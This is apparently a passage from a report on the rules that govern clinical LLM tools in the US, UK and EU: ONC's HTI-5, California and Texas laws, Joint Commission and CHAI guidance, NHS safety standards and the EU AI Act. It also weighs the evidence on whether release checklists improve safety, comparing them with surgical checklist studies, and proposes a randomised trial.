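ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5, appeared on 28 October. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* lists what the rule removes from the decision-support criterion: the source attributes, users' right to access and modify them, and the developer's duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The old requirements apply until these changes take effect on 28 December 2026, in about three weeks.

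Developers had told ONC that most clinical users didn't engage with the information. That's plausible, since a doctor in clinic has little reason to read about a model's training data. A hospital committee deciding whether to buy the tool has much more reason to read it, so low use by clinicians is weak evidence of its value to the committee. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

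ONC kept the privacy and security criteria, the quality management system requirement, and a duty to support feedback on decision support based on published evidence. But it ended developers' real-world testing plans and limited their reports of results to software connections. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) expects hospitals to rely more on contracts for what certification used to guarantee, and advises them to review their licence and service agreements. A hospital that uses model cards now should download the current ones and write the same information and a requirement for notice of model changes into its next contract.

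### State laws that depend on human review

Laws in California and Texas both refer to human review, but with different effects. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write messages about a patient's clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover administrative messages, such as appointment reminders.

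Reviewing an AI-drafted reply therefore removes the need to tell the patient that AI was used. The law doesn't define how thorough the review must be. Doctors in the portal simulation often sent faulty drafts unedited, and in California those replies could legally have gone to patients with no mention of AI if the doctors had read them. A hospital can still include the notice if it wants patients to know.

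Texas's Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, allows a practitioner to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record. The practitioner must review all records created with AI according to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and must tell patients about the use of AI. This provision clearly covers a tool that suggests a diagnosis from the chart, but it may not cover one that only reformats a letter.

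Neither law sets a minimum detection rate or requires a hospital to show that reviewers have enough time. These descriptions cover the laws as enacted, so a hospital should check for amendments and for newer laws in its state.

### The Joint Commission's guidance is voluntary

The Joint Commission and CHAI issued joint guidance in September 2025. Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* covers clinical, administrative and operational AI, whether or not FDA regulates it. It has seven elements:

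| Element | What a hospital should do |
|---|---|
| Policies and governance | Name someone with technical expertise to lead, and keep the board informed |
| Privacy and transparency | Tell patients when AI directly affects their care, where appropriate, and seek consent where relevant |
| Data security | Encrypt data, control access, assess security regularly and plan for incidents |
| Quality monitoring | Test tools regularly, with more frequent checks for those close to clinical decisions |
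| Safety reporting | Share events confidentially with an independent organisation |
| Risk and bias | Ask suppliers about known limits, and test on the local population |
| Training | Teach staff how to use each tool and where it fails |

The guidance's monitoring element comes closest to the controls an LLM tool needs. Under it, hospitals should compare outputs with known values, which they can do with a reference set. They should also agree on a way for suppliers to report model changes that might call for an extra check. But the guidance sets no error limits and doesn't mention prompt injection.

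None of this is a condition of accreditation. In January 2026, Cohen noted that the Joint Commission hadn't said it would add the guidance to its accreditation rules, though he saw signs that it might. The planned certification based on CHAI's 2026 playbooks is also voluntary. A hospital could still treat the seven elements as a likely direction for future standards, especially since several of them, such as named leadership and incident reporting, require few resources to set up.

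Some duties in the guidance are already law. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires safeguards for identifiable patient data and agreements with suppliers that handle it. It also limits many uses to the minimum data necessary. This limit gives part of least privilege a legal basis, although it exists to protect privacy rather than to stop an attacker from changing an answer.

### The NHS requires a safety case

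In England, two NHS standards apply to health IT, whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys the software. NHS England treats both as mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Hospitals elsewhere could usefully copy these requirements.

Each organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. The team keeps a hazard log, which records what could go wrong, the possible causes, the harm to patients, the controls and the remaining risk. For a discharge tool, one hazard could be that the summary lists a stopped medicine as continued. The causes might include a misread note and a hurried review, and the controls might include a software medication check and a pharmacist's approval.

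In the clinical safety case report, the team then uses this evidence to argue that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The team has to explain why the controls are sufficient, which a checklist of yes/no answers doesn't do. The manufacturer's safety case can't replace the hospital's, because only the hospital knows its staffing, local settings and connected systems. Both standards predate today's LLMs and leave it to the team to identify hazards such as prompt injection. NHS England has been reviewing them, so implementers should check which version is in force.

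NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which record consultations and draft notes, applies these standards to LLMs. It calls for the hospital to complete a safety case and a data protection assessment, and for clinicians to review the output. Under the guidance, a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise is likely to be a medical device, but one that only transcribes may not be. This classification is stricter than the FDA's approach to discharge papers.

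The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, said in 2023 that a general-purpose LLM with no medical claims is unlikely to be a medical device, but that one a developer adapts for a medical purpose probably is. The MHRA has since tested regulatory questions on real AI products in its AI Airlock programme, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

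### The EU's rules are stricter, but their dates have moved

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies a medical AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs such an assessment, while a tool that only edits the wording of a letter usually doesn't. The Act separately lists emergency patient triage as high-risk.

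Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The Act mentions automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A 30-day limit like Bonn's could be too short for these logs.

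The Act as adopted applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, and to the separately listed uses, such as triage, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties to no later than 2 August 2028 for medical devices and 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. A month later, it proposed changes to device law under which the high-risk rules would no longer apply directly to most medical devices. Anyone planning a release should check the current text of the Act rather than rely on the original dates. The existing device rules apply in the meantime.

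### Which controls are compulsory?

| Control | Legal source | Tools covered | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device requirements | US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Functions that count as devices | Yes, unless FDA chooses not to enforce them |
| Reviewable basis for advice | The same Act, as amended in 2016 | Decision support for clinicians | Only to stay outside device rules |
| Model card and risk management | ONC certification | Predictive tools supplied with certified EHRs | For certified developers, until 28 December 2026 |
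| Data safeguards | HIPAA | Tools that use identifiable patient data | Yes |
| Disclosure or human review | California AB 3030 | AI-written messages with clinical information | Yes |
| Disclosure and human review | Texas SB 1188 | AI used for diagnostic purposes | Yes |
| Local testing and monitoring | Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | All health AI | No |
| Hazard log and safety case | DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Health IT in the NHS in England | Yes |
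| Oversight, logs and cybersecurity | EU AI Act | High-risk systems | Yes, from the dates in the current text |

None of the sources in the table explicitly requires a prompt injection test. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires high-risk systems, where appropriate, to resist inputs designed to make the model err. A hazard log should also cover injection if the tool reads external documents. In both cases, someone has to recognise that the general duty applies to hidden instructions.

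The sources in the table also don't expressly require several other controls specific to LLMs: version numbers for prompts, a check that each citation supports its statement, a count of omissions, planted errors to test reviewers, or a comparison of an LLM judge with clinicians. A hospital that wants these from a supplier has to put them in the contract. For prompt injection, the contract could require test results for every place where the tool reads outside text, and a new test whenever the model or its permissions change.

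## Is there evidence that checklists make these tools safer?

There is almost no evidence that checklists make patients safer. A checklist protects patients only if hospitals carry out the checks, the results predict how the tool will perform in use, and acting on those results prevents harm. There is some evidence that hospitals do the checks, but less that the results predict performance.

### Do hospitals carry out the checks?

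*Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* (Idnay, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 36 US medical research institutions. Seven (19.4%) had not evaluated the LLMs they had deployed, and half had tested for hallucinations. The answers come from an earlier period, when 27 of the 36 were still experimenting with generative AI and some had nothing in routine use.

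Newer figures look better. In May and June 2026, the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, and the company KLAS Research interviewed 27 US health system leaders. According to UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), 92% evaluate other companies' AI tools before deployment, but only 44% have a dedicated environment for testing them. The 92% is about 23 of 25 organisations, so even if the sample were random, the true share could be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence). UPMC promotes its own testing platform in the same announcement.

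A hospital that "evaluates" a tool may do very little testing. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports that some health systems use "validation" to mean checking a workflow, while others use it to mean tracking accuracy, bias and clinical safety over time. The 92% could include both a hospital that ran a small pilot and one that tested hundreds of cases.

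The best national figures concern predictive AI, such as risk scores. ONC analysed a 2024 survey of US hospitals and separated those that evaluated any of their models from those that evaluated all or most:

| Check | Any models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after release | 79% | 58% |

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, reports that 58% of hospitals monitor their AI in some way.

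There is no equivalent table for LLMs. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) asked hospitals what share of their generative AI tools they had evaluated on their own data for accuracy, for bias, and after release. The association sells the data, but nobody seems to have published the answers. Richwine and colleagues used the same survey to measure adoption and found that 61% of hospitals had generative AI built into the EHR. The comparable figure a year earlier was 32%, so many hospitals had to evaluate their first such tools within a few months.

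Organisations do not always complete safety checks, even when the law requires them. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, used freedom of information requests to ask 239 NHS organisations in England about the two compulsory safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160. In the median organisation, only 25.6% of digital tools had safety cases for both standards. Across all tools with data, about 70% had neither. Sixteen organisations had no documented assurance for any tool.

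The study covers all digital tools, not only LLMs. It counts documents, and a missing document doesn't prove that nobody considered the risks. But no central body monitors compliance with the two standards, and a hospital that can't produce a safety case will struggle to update it when the supplier changes the model.

### Do test results predict performance in use?

Testing a model on its own is a poor way to predict how well it will work in practice. Models that excel at medical exams didn't help the public make better decisions in the Oxford trial, and Stanford's team found that benchmarks weren't enough to judge ChatEHR. Users' opinions can mislead too. Junior doctors rated PEACH highly, but it didn't significantly reduce documentation time in a later trial.

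Measurements from real work seem to predict error rates better. The hallucination rate in ChatEHR's summaries barely changed between the pilot and the wider release. That's only one tool, and software of unknown accuracy counted the hallucinations, but it suggests that a pilot can predict the error rate when the users and tasks stay similar.

Performance can also change after release. The 2026 review of hospital AI describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose area under the ROC curve stayed near 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between periods. A single test in a good week would have overstated the tool's overall performance.

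*Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital documentation, messaging and administration. Workload, logged efficiency, adoption and safety didn't consistently improve together, and a tool with good average quality could still make serious errors and need a lot of checking. A release gate based only on average accuracy could therefore approve a tool that makes dangerous mistakes and saves no time.

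Published trials can't fill the gap, because most test old models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, analysed 11,628 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Among papers that named a model, the average time between the release of the newest model named and the paper's publication rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months).

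Some of that rise is automatic, since a model that gets no new releases ages by one quarter every quarter. If researchers had kept studying the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average would have reached 10.92 quarters. Their move to newer models offset only 56% of the automatic increase.

Only 2.5% of the papers used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. The share was about 9% for summaries of medical conversations (5 of 54 papers), but about 1% for medical question answering (9 of 835) and AI agents (7 of 678). Among the technical and safety themes, it was lowest for benchmark validity, followed by safety guardrails, at about 0.7% each.

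Randomised trials were the least current of the original studies. Of those that named a model, 62% tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the choice of model, rather than the time a trial takes, explains most of the gap. Only 22 trials tested a family still in development, though, so the length of trials may still contribute.

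Half of the randomised trials that named a model didn't specify its version. A hospital that accepts such a trial as evidence for a checklist item may be approving a different product from the one the researchers tested. Results from running the current version on the hospital's own reference set are better evidence, even if the set has only a few hundred cases.

Researchers would need live results for tools that failed release tests as well as tools that passed to find out how well the tests predict performance. Hospitals rarely have live results for tools that failed, because those tools don't go live. If every released tool scored between 95% and 98% on the test, researchers could hardly use the scores to tell safer tools from less safe ones, even if the test is very good at catching bad tools.

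### Does completing a checklist reduce harm?

Nobody seems to have published a controlled or before-and-after study of an AI release checklist. Such a study would compare harm, or at least serious errors reaching patients' records, with and without the checklist. CHAI's frameworks, Duke's tiers for saved prompts and the 16-item security checklist by Goh and colleagues are all based on expert judgement about what should help.

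Surveys can't replace that comparison. None of the 36 institutions in Idnay and colleagues' survey reported better patient outcomes from generative AI, but the survey didn't measure outcomes, and some respondents thought it was too early to tell.

### What happened with surgical checklists

The closest comparison with good data is the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. The operating team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room to confirm 19 items in all, such as the patient's identity and whether antibiotics are due.

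*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patient outcomes before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a surgical checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% of about 3,700 patients to 0.8% of about 4,000, and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements at the hospitals could explain part of the fall.

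Ontario later required its hospitals to use a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, an odds ratio of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). This rules out anything like the near-halving of deaths reported in 2009, but the interval is compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, so the study doesn't show that the checklist was useless.

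Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher, argued in an accompanying editorial that many Ontario teams probably weren't really using the checklist, although hospitals reported almost complete compliance. The eight hospitals in the 2009 study had chosen to take part and had training and local leaders, while Ontario's were following an order. Three months may also be too short to change how a team works. Ontario's patients also had a lower risk of death before the checklist, so there were fewer deaths to prevent.

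A randomised trial somewhat supports the view that implementation matters. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist in stages, in random order, across surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

As with surgical checklists, staff can complete an AI checklist without doing the checks properly. A surgical team can tick a box without stopping to talk, and a hospital can record that it tested for prompt injection after trying only ten hostile questions.

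The comparison is weak in other ways. A surgical team uses its checklist at every operation and can fix a problem within minutes. A committee completes a release checklist long before most of the affected patients arrive, and the model may change in the meantime. Many surgical items also prompt an action that researchers had already shown to work, such as giving antibiotics before the incision, whereas nobody has established how much harm most AI checks prevent. Harm from these tools is also harder to count than deaths after surgery, because a wrong dose in a summary may hurt someone months later at another clinic.

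One difference favours the AI checklist. Used as a release gate, it can keep a bad tool away from every patient, so it might be worthwhile even if it stops only one tool in 20. A before-and-after study of released tools would miss this benefit.

### Objections and replies

Critics of checklists worry most that staff will tick the boxes without doing the checks, and there is good evidence of this from surgery. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, observed 142 operations on children at a single hospital. The hospital's records showed full compliance with the pre-incision checks, but teams carried out an average of only four of the 13 items.

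A release checklist can make it harder to claim a check that nobody did by asking for results instead of a yes or no. "Two pharmacists checked 200 answers and found four faults" is much harder to write without doing the work than "accuracy tested". The hospital can also keep a record of tools that were refused, delayed or changed at the gate. If there are none after several years, either every tool was good enough to pass or the committee is approving tools regardless of quality.

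Small hospitals may not be able to afford thorough checks. Glenn Cohen told Harvard Gazette that, according to people at major health systems, vetting a complex new algorithm and its implementation can cost $300,000 to $500,000. In a Black Book Research survey of 182 hospital leaders, small hospitals allocated a median of 2.3% of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets to AI governance, compared with 6.8% at large health systems (Advisory Board, 2025). Small hospitals presumably also have smaller budgets, so the gap in dollars is proportionally wider.

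Richwine and colleagues found no clear difference in generative AI use between critical access hospitals, which are very small and mostly rural, and other hospitals with similar characteristics. However, ONC reports that small and rural hospitals were less likely to evaluate predictive AI locally. Exempting small hospitals from checks would leave their patients less protected when the same tools are used.

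Sharing the evaluation work is a better answer. Cohen favours more central evaluation because repeating the same tests at every hospital and keeping the results private is wasteful. BMJ Group (2026) reports a similar proposal for the NHS by researchers who studied why compliance is low. They want central assessment combined with local risk management, a professional workforce of clinical safety officers, and regulators who can enforce the rules.

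A central body can test the model, the standard prompt and common attacks, but it can't check whether one hospital's index contains the current antibiotic policy or whether its allergy list loads properly. The local checks can be fairly modest for a narrow tool. If two pharmacists each check 200 answers at five minutes per answer, they would spend about 33 hours in total.

A slow approval process could drive staff to tools that the hospital hasn't checked. TechTarget's *Survey* describes a March 2026 poll of 355 US doctors and nurses for the publisher Wolters Kluwer. In the poll, 48% used generative AI at work every day, but only 27% said their organisation had a published policy on it. Roughly one in seven respondents knew of a policy listing approved and unapproved tools.

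The poll doesn't show that slow approval causes unapproved use. Staff may already have an approved tool and not know about the policy, or they may prefer the chatbot they use at home. But the objection is plausible, and a hospital can respond without dropping its checks. It can quickly approve one general tool for questions that contain no patient data, then take longer to review tools that read charts or prepare orders. Duke's tiers similarly let clinicians use personal prompts straight away.

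**Industry influence.** Suppliers with an interest in lenient thresholds helped lead CHAI's work group on decision support. Some of the evidence for stronger governance also comes from organisations with a commercial interest, including UPMC and Wolters Kluwer. Excluding suppliers would probably make the checklists worse by losing their knowledge of the tools. It's more practical to publish the reason for each threshold, as CHAI does for many measures in its framework for agents, and to let hospitals set stricter limits. A lenient threshold does less damage if the supplier must also hand over the raw results.

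### A study that could settle the question

A trial could randomly assign half of the hospitals that plan to introduce the same discharge summary tool to follow a full release checklist, with local tests, planted errors and the power to refuse the tool. The other hospitals would follow their usual process. Clinicians who don't know which group a hospital is in would then compare signed summaries with the charts and count serious errors.

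The count has to include every hospital from the same starting date, even those that delay or reject the tool and keep writing summaries by hand. Otherwise, the trial would miss both the harm avoided by refusing a bad tool and the harm caused by delaying a good one. Researchers should also record staff hours and the use of unapproved tools to test the objections about cost and delay.

The number of summaries needed in each group, before allowing for differences between hospitals, is about

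n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of summaries with a serious error in the two groups. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose the checklist cuts serious errors from 2% to 1%. The formula gives about 2,300 summaries per group.

Summaries from the same hospital tend to resemble each other, so the trial needs more summaries. If reviewers check 200 per hospital and the correlation within hospitals is 0.005, the number roughly doubles, to 24 hospitals and 4,800 summaries in each group. At 15 minutes per summary, reviewing both groups would take 2,400 hours. That's a lot of work but realistic, given that clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling claims for VeriFact. A trial that counted deaths would have to be far larger.

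The same trial could measure how well the tests predict live performance. Researchers would run the release tests at all 48 hospitals but withhold the results from the comparison group, unless they found a fault too dangerous to ignore. Some of those hospitals would then release a tool that had failed the tests, so researchers could make the missing comparison between test scores and live errors.

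Observers should also check how thoroughly the hospitals carry out the tests. Otherwise, if the trial found no benefit, researchers would not know whether the checklist didn't work or the hospitals hadn't used it, as was the case in Ontario.
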